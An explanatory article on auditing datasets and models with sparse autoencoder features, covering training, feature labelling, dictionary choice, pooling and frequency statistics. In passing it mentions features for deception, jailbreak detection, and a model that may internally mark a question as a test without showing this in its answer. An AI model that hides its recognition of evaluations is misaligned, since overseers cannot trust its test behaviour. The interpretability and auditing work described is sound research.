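# Auditing datasets and models with sparse feature statistics: bias, missing concepts and how far to trust the results

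## What sparse features are and what an audit counts

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger model into thousands or millions of separate signals, called features, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. The method comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but it can also be used to study data. An auditor can pass a collection of texts or images through a model, record which features are active and how strongly, and add up the results. The totals form a profile of the collection, which the auditor can check for groups or settings that appear too often, missing subjects, dangerous material, and differences between what two models write.

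Sparse autoencoders are a version of dictionary learning, an older family of techniques that represent each data point as a sum of a few elements from a large stock. Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to language models by 2021. Sparse autoencoders took hold in 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI applied them to their commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Dataset audits date from 2025. Choi and Lim worked on images in *ConceptScope* (2025), and Jiang, Sun and colleagues worked on text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

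### Activations and mixed neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision model cuts an image into patches. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token or patch. These numbers are called activations, and they contain all the information available to later layers. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the list passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers.

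Most neurons (single units in a layer) don't stand for just one thing, so an auditor can't read the activations directly. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which they could observe this. One network had to represent five properties in two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was only rarely present, the network kept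 more of them, along directions that were not at right angles, so the presence of one looked like a faint presence of others. Rare properties seldom occur together, and the network could filter out much of the resulting noise. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Forcing a network to use fewer neurons at once does not stop neurons from mixing concepts. Bricken and colleagues tried it and used a small calculation to explain why it failed. In their example, a neuron either fires or stays silent in each of four equally likely situations, and each situation is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the error, so it favours the neuron that fires in two situations. Researchers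 therefore leave the model as it is and separate the concepts afterwards with a second network.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The second network is the sparse autoencoder. It has an encoder, which turns the activations on one token into feature values, and a decoder, which turns the feature values back into activations. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the model's activations on one token, a list of $D$ numbers. The encoder computes

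$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

where the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ come from training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $\mathbf{a}$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ usually much larger than $D$. Each entry is one feature, and the number in it is that feature's activation value on the token. A feature "fires" when the value is above zero. The decoder then computes

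$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations and belongs to one feature. The decoder adds these directions up, each in proportion to its feature's value. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$$

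The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of all feature values multiplied by $\lambda$, so every active feature adds to the loss. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, the network could reproduce its input without disentangling anything.

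Recovering $M$ unknown values from only $D$ numbers has no single answer in general, and the penalty makes it possible by requiring nearly all the values to be zero. Sparsity also matches the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a whole dataset may span a huge range of subjects, while one sentence or photograph touches only a few.

With this formula, an autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate, so Templeton and colleagues multiply each value by the length of its column before adding it to the penalty. The penalty also makes the values of active features too small. A common alternative, top-K, drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.

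One of the two numbers that describe a finished autoencoder is its dictionary size $M$, the number of features it has learned. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Jiang and colleagues ran their text analysis on one with 65,536. Larger dictionaries split concepts into finer features. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million dictionary becomes two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. But $M$ can overstate how many features are in use. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones.

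The other number is how many features are active on a token. In all three Claude dictionaries the average was below 300. Top-K autoencoders fix the number in advance, so even a token that carries almost no information activates $K$ features. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents a variant that lets the number vary, and it ranged from one feature on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The low end came from the marker that opens a text, where the activations hold little information. The difference probably matters for an audit, because a feature that fires only to bring the total to $K$ still adds to the count.

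The reconstruction is also incomplete. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a feature count would miss up to 35% of it.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered columns without names. Column 42 may respond to text about dogs, but someone has to read the text to find out. Peng and colleagues distinguish features from concepts. A feature is a numerical value that the autoencoder computes. A concept is a quality that an input may or may not have and that a person can put into words, such as "mentions a dog". A feature label is a short description of the concept that the feature seems to represent.

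Millions of features are too many for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran autoencoders over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, included the activation values, and asked an open language model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. They judged each description by how well a scoring model could use it to guess which new passages made the feature fire. Jiang and colleagues label each feature from only ten random phrases on which it fires and ten on which it does not. For images, Choi and Lim gave GPT-4o the pictures that activate a feature most strongly, with the relevant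 regions marked.

A feature's label depends on which examples are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples were specific and accurate for those examples but didn't describe the feature's weaker firings. Sampling evenly across the whole range of firing strengths sometimes gave labels too broad to be informative. If an auditor counts every firing under a label that describes only the strong ones, the count won't quite measure what the label describes.

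Some labels are bad. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five features of one dictionary with GPT-4's description of each and a score, which is the correlation between the activations predicted from the description and the real ones. The scores ran from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a feature that responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. Those labels are three years old and the dictionary belonged to a tiny model, but a fluent description with a score around zero can still mislead anyone who sees only the description.

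### What the audit counts

An audit uses two quantities for each feature. Firing frequency is the share of documents or images in the dataset on which the feature is active. Activation strength is the size of the feature's value, usually averaged over the dataset.

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes, has a class for leatherback sea turtles. According to Choi and Lim, about 75% of its images show the animal on a beach and 15% show it underwater. If a dictionary had perfect features for both settings, the beach feature would fire on about three in four of these images, a firing frequency of 0.75, and the underwater feature would have a frequency of 0.15. An audit can also measure how strongly a feature fires. Choi and Lim average a feature's value over all the patches of an image (one form of pooling), so a photograph that is mostly sand contributes more to the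 beach feature's strength than one with a strip of shore behind the turtle.

A feature's high frequency is not automatically a finding, because its label may be a poor guide to when it fires. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), one feature fired on 99.3% of 500,000 samples, but its label predicted its firing with an F1 of only 0.40 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and misses and false alarms both lower it). Another feature, for a raised hemidiaphragm, fired on 159 samples and scored 0.97. Frequency and label quality showed no correlation across the whole dictionary, but an auditor who starts with the most frequent features will meet ones like the 99.3% feature early.

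The model that turns the data into feature values can be different from the model under audit. Interpretability researchers normally train an autoencoder on the model they want to explain. Jiang and colleagues instead use one "reader" model with one autoencoder, which can process texts from any source, including the answers of models whose internals only their developers can see.

From the counts an auditor can work on four questions:

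- What is over-represented? The beach in the turtle class is an example, and so is one group of people who keep turning up in one role.
- What is missing? A feature that fires regularly in a comparable dataset and hardly ever in this one points to a gap.
- What does a model do differently from other models, or do badly? Here the counts run over the model's answers, or over the test questions that it gets wrong.
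- What safety-relevant material is present? Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for security holes in code, slurs and subtler bias, deception, and dangerous content such as the making of bioweapons.

### Why auditors want it

The main advantage of sparse features is that auditors don't have to list concepts in advance. Conventional audits check for named attributes, and paying people to annotate each one is expensive. Captioning every image with a vision-language model is cheaper, but Choi and Lim note that captions vary in detail and use different words for the same thing, which makes them awkward to count. An autoencoder applies the same dictionary to every item. It also suggests possibilities the auditor had not considered. Peng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who knows what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks on a headline.

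The dictionary's contents depend on the data the autoencoder was trained on. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in that data almost always had their own feature, while most rarely mentioned ones did not.

Peng and colleagues also concede that, in large comparisons, autoencoders have lost to simpler methods at detecting a concept named in advance and at steering a model's output towards one. They offer a plausible reason for the detection result, which is that feature values are an imperfect copy of the activations and so contain less information about any given concept. They argue for autoencoders as a tool for discovery, but an audit also involves detection. Noticing that beaches matter in the turtle class is discovery. The figure "75% of the images" is a detection claim, and it is less trustworthy than the discovery when it comes straight from the feature.

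### A firing feature is evidence

A feature firing is evidence that a concept is present, but counting activations can understate or overstate how often the concept appears. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires only on apostrophes but misses some, such as those in "we'll" and "don't", which other features cover. A count of that feature would understate how many apostrophes a text contains. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to the bridge itself and weakly to other bridges and tourist sights, so a count that includes weak activations would overstate how often the bridge appears. Templeton and colleagues could measure how reliably the concept was present when a feature fired. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when the concept is present, and frequency estimates depend more on this second measure.

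*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes a deeper limit. If two things always occur together in an autoencoder's training activations, no method that only reconstructs those activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If Choi and Lim had trained their autoencoder only on turtle photographs, and every turtle had been on a beach, a single feature could have covered both turtle and beach, hiding the skew toward beaches from an auditor. They instead trained on all of ImageNet, where beaches also occur without turtles.

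As a safeguard, Peng and colleagues propose annotating the data directly for a concept once the features have pointed to it, and using those annotations in place of the activations. For the turtles, that means counting the photographs that show a beach.

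## Choosing the model and the feature dictionary

An auditor first has to choose a model to pass the data through and a feature dictionary for one of its layers. These choices limit what the audit can find, because a concept without a feature won't show up in any count.

### The audited model's own dictionary or a reader's

An audit of what happens inside a model needs a dictionary trained on that model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of dictionaries that the Qwen Team published for its own language models. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the features by activation strength on that answer and found a strongly active Chinese-language feature. Suppressing it during generation removed the Chinese text and left the English answer intact. A dictionary for another model could have flagged the Chinese text, but the team could not have used it to find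 and change the cause inside Qwen3.

For an audit of data, a reader model is enough, because its features respond to the text itself, whoever wrote it. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other frontier models by passing them all through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They did this without a feature dictionary for any of the ten models they compared.

Using one reader for both models' answers also makes the counts comparable. To find what one model does more than another, an auditor subtracts a feature's firing frequency in one set of answers from its frequency in the other, so both frequencies must be for the same feature. If each model had its own dictionary, the auditor would first have to match features between the two dictionaries.

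A reader can't detect what the audited model computes but doesn't write down. For example, the model's activations may mark a question as a test while its answer gives no sign of this.

### How large a reader

A larger reader model takes more compute to run, so Jiang and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the larger model was worth the extra compute. As far as they know, the two models' feature dictionaries had the same architecture, number of features and training data (LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations).

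They took 1,000 documents from each of three sources: the Pile (a large mixture of text), abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. They sampled 100 of the features that fired on more than 10% of the documents and wrote a new label for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which documents matched each label, and they computed an F1 score for each feature by comparing where it fired with those judgements. On the GPT-5 answers, which most resemble the dictionaries' training data, the median F1 was significantly higher for the 70B reader. On the Pile and the biology abstracts, the reader's size made little difference.

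This suggests that a small reader is enough for general text and that a large one helps mainly with chat data. But the test covered only common features, and an audit for rare or missing concepts depends on features that may fire on one document in a thousand.

Dictionary size may matter more than the size of the reader model. Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiments with dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. In retrieving documents with a given property, a larger dictionary helped more than a larger model, and 16,000-feature dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models did about equally well. In another experiment, they hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered some of the combinations, with a lot of noise, using a 65,000-feature Gemma dictionary,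 but none using a 16,000-feature one. The smaller dictionary often had no relevant feature. For instance, none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

The Gemma dictionaries did notably worse than the Llama one at describing differences between datasets. The two set-ups also differ in model family, model size and whether the model was trained to follow instructions, so it isn't clear which of these is responsible.

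### Which dictionaries exist

Most auditors will use a published dictionary. The main open ones for text are:

- **Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, chat versions.** Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one dictionary for each on chat data. Jiang and colleagues used these.
- **Llama 3.1 8B, base version.** An open suite of 256 dictionaries covers every layer and sublayer, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* lists another, from the research group EleutherAI, with about 262,000 features.
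- **Gemma.** Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models in 2024 and a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in 2025.
- **Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.** *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per dictionary.

Access to a feature dictionary can change. Jiang and colleagues ran their texts through Goodfire's API, which accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text. Goodfire deprecated its API and demo interface in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, now offers labels and an activation API for the 70B dictionary.

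### Layer and number of active features

A published dictionary often determines which layer an auditor uses. Goodfire used layer 50 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Templeton and colleagues used the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they thought it was likely to contain abstract features, such as those for deception or for errors in code. They also chose the activations that pass from layer to layer over those inside a layer, partly because the list is shorter and so takes less compute to process. These reasons are sensible, but they did not come from a comparison of layers. With a suite like the Qwen one, an auditor can run the same sample through several layers and keep the one whose features best match the concepts of interest.

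For most models, Qwen-Scope also offers either 50 or 100 active features per token. Keeping 100 includes weaker features, which should catch more faint mentions of a concept but also add more doubtful firings to the count. Published dictionaries may be poorly suited to auditing in this respect. Goodfire found that narrower and sparser dictionaries than usual worked better for steering a model's output, but expected this to conflict with using the features as classifiers, as an audit does.

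The rule that decides which features are active also affects which concepts can have a feature. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes what each type of encoder assumes. With ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The same is true of JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. If no flat boundary can separate a concept's activations from the rest, no single feature can match the concept well. Top-K encoders allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, which suits some concepts badly because one concept may need a single direction and another may need many.

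In artificial data with known clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries had low F1 scores on the cluster that a flat boundary couldn't isolate. Top-K dictionaries reconstructed a cluster poorly when it had more dimensions than K. Hindupur and colleagues saw similar limits in a small language model and a vision model. Their own encoder, which measures distance from learned prototypes, did better. In an audit, a larger dictionary of the same type may therefore still miss a concept. Running a second dictionary of a different type partly guards against this.

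### Concepts without a feature

An autoencoder learns a limited number of features, and training favors those that lower the reconstruction error over the whole training set. A feature for a concept that appears once in a hundred million tokens would lower that error very little, so the autoencoder learns features for more common concepts instead. The dictionary then has no column for the rare concept, even if that concept is frequent in the data under audit. Its activity ends up in the columns of related features or in the reconstruction error, so the concept looks absent to the auditor.

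In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how often a dictionary lacks a feature for a concept the model knows, using the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

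"Scaling Monosemanticity" took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared whether a dictionary had a feature for each concept with how often the concept's name appeared in a stand-in for the dictionary's training data. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same reasoning, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features.

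If this rule carried over to a dictionary with 65,536 features, a concept would need to appear about once in 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, to get its own feature. This is a rough extrapolation to a different model and different data, but it suggests that a dictionary of this size is likely to miss many specific concepts.

Activations can contain information that has no feature of its own in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent with one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". An auditor who looks at features one at a time would miss the city, but one who looked for the two together might find it.

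Most features in the largest Claude dictionary of 2024 were dead, but the Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries, so nominal size is now a better guide to how many features are in use. Dictionaries can still miss rare concepts, as the missing Croatian feature shows. Before counting anything, auditors can run Anthropic's test by listing the concepts that the dataset ought to contain, giving the reader a sentence about each, and checking whether a suitable feature fires.

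### Dictionaries for specialist subjects

For a rare or specialist subject, adapting an existing dictionary usually takes less compute than training an enormous one. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from a general dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B. For physics, they used a 9,200-token sample of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large web collection, then continued training the dictionary on that text. Each experiment took under 12 hours on four GPUs.

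For adapting the dictionary to physics, retrieving text by meaning worked better than retrieving it by keywords, especially when the dictionary was tested on physics material in a different format. Coverage was measured by checking which words the features pushed the model towards and grouping those words by how often they occurred in physics papers. The adapted dictionary covered clearly more of the rare words, many of them physics terms, than a dictionary trained further on general web text. A repeat with toxic text gave similar results.

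Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell from the Claude test whether a concept had to be common in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, because the two datasets were nearly the same. Muhamed and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the dictionary's data, and coverage of rare words improved, so the dictionary's data matters independently of the model's.

They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $N$ examples in a batch. The tilted version minimises

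$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ sets how much the worst examples count. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2. With $t = 1$ the tilted loss is about 3.7, and with $t = 10$ it is about 4.9, close to the worst of the four. Rare concepts tend to be among the badly reconstructed examples, so the objective pushes the dictionary to cover them. Muhamed and colleagues found that this improved recall at some cost in precision. An auditor checking whether a concept occurs at all would probably accept that trade, but one estimating its frequency would have to allow for more false alarms.

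Their best-known figure comes from a test of bias in which they trained a small classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the job perfectly. Then they removed gender-related features and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The specialised dictionary increased accuracy by 12.5% on the group for which the classifier did worst. This is good evidence that the adapted features separate gender from profession more cleanly, but it does little to show whether counting them gives accurate frequencies.

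A smaller comparison on school and college textbooks, also with Gemma 2B, gives a reason to be careful with continued training. The adapted dictionary reconstructed the textbook activations well, but its features were nearly identical to the old ones and fired on the same passages, so an auditor would have got the same labels. A small extra dictionary, trained only on the part of the activations that the general one failed to reconstruct, did slightly worse on reconstruction but found rarer features. Two people who didn't know which dictionary each feature came from rated its features as more specific to the subject than those of a small dictionary trained on the textbooks from scratch.

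For counting, the extra dictionary looks like the better option because it keeps the general features and their labels and adds new columns for the specialist subject. Both studies used only small models, though, and neither measured how accurate the resulting frequencies were. A later section describes a dictionary adapted to safety-related text.

### Labels removed on purpose

A feature may also be missing because the dictionary's maker removed it. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of them. They suggest the gap may exist because Goodfire removed harmful features. Goodfire says it filtered out features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours.

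That probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 4,015 features, or 6.1%. Goodfire says it removed about 3.5% of the 70B dictionary, which is about 2,300 features, including dead ones. If both numbers refer to the same release, about 1,700 descriptions are missing for some other reason. For the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, it removed about 30%.

Removing features from the dictionary may hardly affect an audit of bias in job descriptions, but it matters a lot for a safety audit, because the removed features are the ones the auditor most wants to count. If no feature for weapons instructions fires, the dataset may contain no such instructions, or the dictionary may no longer have the feature.

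The retrieval tests by Jiang and colleagues give a hint of this. On the Pile, the features did much worse than a search with OpenAI's text embeddings on two sensitive queries. They scored 0.06 against 0.44 for sexually explicit text, and 0.18 against 0.46 for angry or hostile language, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Removal can't be the only cause, since the features also did much worse on questions about programming (0.20 against 0.76), and at least one feature for erotic passages had survived.

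If only the description is missing, an auditor can count the feature by its number and write a new label from the passages where it fires. If the feature itself has been removed, the auditor can request it or use another dictionary. The Goodfire model card for the 8B dictionary gives an address where safety researchers can request the removed features. The Qwen dictionaries are an alternative, since the Qwen Team used features from them to classify toxic text.

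### How far to trust benchmark scores

Auditors choosing among several dictionaries may want to compare benchmark scores, which usually come from a test suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of SAEBench's evaluations and found that two should not be used.

Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether deleting a few features makes one concept harder to detect without harming the detection of related ones. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether deleting features removes a planted bias. When Chanin ran Targeted Probe Perturbation five times on the same dictionary, deleting 50 features each time, the average score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as the dictionaries were trained for longer, which would mean that an untrained dictionary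 is better than a trained one.

Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to test a perfect dictionary. On the bias-removal test at its standard setting, that dictionary scored worse than 11 of 35 trained ones.

The most reliable evaluation was sae-probes, which trains simple classifiers on a few features at a time across 113 datasets, but even it had trouble distinguishing similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were distinguishable from random variation between runs. Four of the seven were basic measures of reconstruction. A small difference between two published scores is therefore a poor reason to prefer one dictionary.

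On the artificial data, the scores of classifiers of this kind correlated more strongly with how closely the learned feature directions matched the true ones (0.87 in one set of tests) than with whether the features fired on the right inputs (0.51). Chanin attributes this to each classifier setting its own threshold, so a feature that fires too often is not penalized. An audit that counts every firing does not correct for this, so a dictionary with a good score could still give inflated frequencies. A small sample of the auditor's own data, with a label and a judged F1 for each important feature, is a better guide than the benchmark.

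### Choices by audit question

| Audit question | Model and dictionary | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| What is over-represented in a text collection? | One reader; a small one may do outside chat data | Rewrite labels using the collection itself |
| What is missing? | The largest dictionary available | Check first that each expected concept has a feature |
| How do several models' answers differ? | One large reader with a dictionary trained on chat data, used for every model | Differences that never reach the text stay hidden |
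| Why does a model behave in a certain way? | The model's own dictionary | Outsiders can do this only for open models |
| Is there dangerous or explicit material? | A dictionary with its harmful features intact | A count of zero may reflect a removed feature |
| What does a specialist collection contain? | A general dictionary plus a small one trained on the subject | Check that the added features are new |

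## Turning feature activations into dataset statistics

Running a collection of documents through a reader model produces one value per feature on every token. For a single 1,000-token document and a dictionary of 65,536 features, that is about 65 million values. An auditor first pools these values, reducing them to one per feature for the document. The auditor then combines the pooled values across documents into a figure for the whole dataset and compares it with a figure from another source.

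### From tokens to one value per document

Suppose a feature fires in two documents. Document X has 10 tokens, and the feature fires on one of them with a value of 8. Document Y has 1,000 tokens, and the feature fires on 50 of them with a value of 2 each time. Which document has more of the feature depends on the pooling rule.

| Pooling rule | X | Y | Audit question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over tokens | 8 | 2 | Which documents contain a clear case, however short? |
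| Maximum, then a yes/no cut at zero | 1 | 1 | How many documents contain it at all? |
| Average per token | 0.8 | 0.1 | How much of each document does it take up? |
| Sum over tokens | 8 | 100 | How much of it does the whole collection hold? |
| Last token only | 8 or 0 | 2 or 0 | What does a short test question ask for? |

Jiang and colleagues convert each document's maximum activation to a yes or no, so the result is easy to read as a share of documents. The rule suits a search for dangerous material, because one paragraph of weapons instructions is enough for a long report to count. But a single weak activation also counts as much as fifty strong ones. The exact cutoff also matters. In the main text of their paper, a document counts when more than one token activates the feature, but in the appendix one token is enough. Document X would not count under the first definition. Moving the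 activation threshold to 3 would keep X and drop Y. An auditor can choose the threshold by reading a small sample of documents at different activation values and finding where the feature's label stops being accurate.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses the average per token so that long test items don't dominate the statistics. The result also depends on the order of averaging. Averaging X and Y separately and then taking the mean of the two gives 0.45, while pooling all 1,010 tokens first gives 0.11, because Y supplies nearly all the tokens.

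*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out that an average doesn't distinguish a steady signal from a spike. A 1,000-token document with one firing of 100 would average 0.1, the same as Y. Choi and Lim's average over image patches has the same problem. A small object with a value of 5 on 2% of the patches and a faint texture with a value of 0.1 everywhere both average 0.1. Length, however, is not a problem for images when every picture is cut into the same number of patches.

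With the last-token rule, an auditor keeps only the features active on the last token of a text. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations on that token can contain information about everything before it. *Qwen-Scope* applies this rule to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Because its encoders cap the number of active features per token, a long question can't contribute more features than a short one. But a subject that comes up early in a document may not show up in the last token's features, so the rule is a poor choice for long texts.

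Two studies compared pooling rules. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used features from Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text. They summed each feature over all tokens and recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1. This did about as well as keeping the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token, and took less computation. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, used features as search terms and found that summing was slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum. They think this is because a sum keeps the evidence from repeated weak firings. They also took the square root of the sum, which would turn sums of 8 and 100 into 2.8 and 10.

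These results are about classification and search, and a plain count has no later step that could give a noisy feature less weight. With Gallifant and colleagues' threshold, a feature that fires at 0.02 on every token would count as present in any document longer than 50 tokens.

An auditor can also average activations before encoding them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes an autoencoder that encodes the mean of the model's activations over a stretch of text, which gives one set of features per stretch. The autoencoder has to be trained on such means, because one trained on single tokens would receive inputs unlike those it learned from.

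### Frequency and strength differences

Let $a_{itj}$ be the value of feature $j$ on token $t$ of document $i$, and let $h_{ij}$ be 1 if the largest of these values in the document exceeds the cut and 0 otherwise. The firing frequency of the feature in dataset $A$, which has $N_A$ documents, is

$$f_j(A) = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i \in A} h_{ij}$$

and the frequency difference between two datasets is

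$$\Delta_j = f_j(A) - f_j(B).$$

If a feature fires in 87 of 1,000 documents in one dataset and 12 of 1,000 in another, the difference is 7.5 percentage points. To compare a target dataset with several others at once, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency among the others from the target's frequency. This picks out features unique to the target. A feature that fires in 60% of documents in the target, 58% in one other dataset and 5% in each of the rest gets a difference of only 2 points.

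They tested the frequency difference on datasets where they knew the answer. They compared film descriptions from each genre with 500 descriptions from outside it. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones and compared each rewritten set with the originals. GPT-5 then graded how well the labels of the top five features matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. The averages were 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For example, one of the top features for the "organized" tone was labeled as question-and-answer transitions in educational content. When GPT-5 instead read both datasets and described the main difference, it scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the frequency difference finds roughly the right concepts but has no clear advantage on easy cases.

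The mean-strength difference uses the pooled values themselves. If $s_{ij}$ is the feature's pooled value in document $i$, then

$$\bar{s}_j(A) = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i \in A} s_{ij}, \qquad \delta_j = \bar{s}_j(A) - \bar{s}_j(B).$$

Choi and Lim average over a class of images in this way and call the result concept strength. The mean strength is the firing frequency multiplied by the average value in the documents where the feature fires. A feature that fires in 10% of documents with an average value of 5 has a mean strength of 0.5, and so does one that fires in 50% of documents with an average value of 1. Reporting the frequency next to the mean strength shows whether a change comes from the frequency or the average value.

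Strengths are also hard to compare between features, because a value of 5 may be ordinary for one and extreme for another. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of that feature's values over both datasets puts the differences on a common scale. Frequencies are already on a common scale, so they are better for ranking thousands of features.

Subtracting frequencies favours common features. A feature that rises from 0.1% to 2% of documents becomes twenty times as frequent, but the difference is only 1.9 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues would discard it, because they keep the 200 features with the largest differences and require at least 3 points. These cutoffs are reasonable for describing how two chatbots generally behave, but an audit for rare dangerous material should also rank features by the ratio of their frequencies, with a minimum number of documents so that a feature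 that fires only once doesn't top the list.

### Pairs of features

Some problems lie in which features appear together, such as insults in texts that mention a religion. Every pair of common features will share some documents by chance, so an auditor needs a measure of how far they exceed chance. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of that ratio. The normalised version, NPMI, divides it by its largest possible value:

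$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents in which feature $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. The result is 1 if the two features always fire together, 0 if they fire independently and −1 if they never fire together.

Suppose one feature fires in 50 of 1,000 documents, another in 40, and both in 20. If the features were independent, we would expect 2 shared documents, so the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is 2.30. Dividing by $-\ln 0.02$, which is 3.91, gives an NPMI of 0.59, slightly below the 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues required when they searched real datasets.

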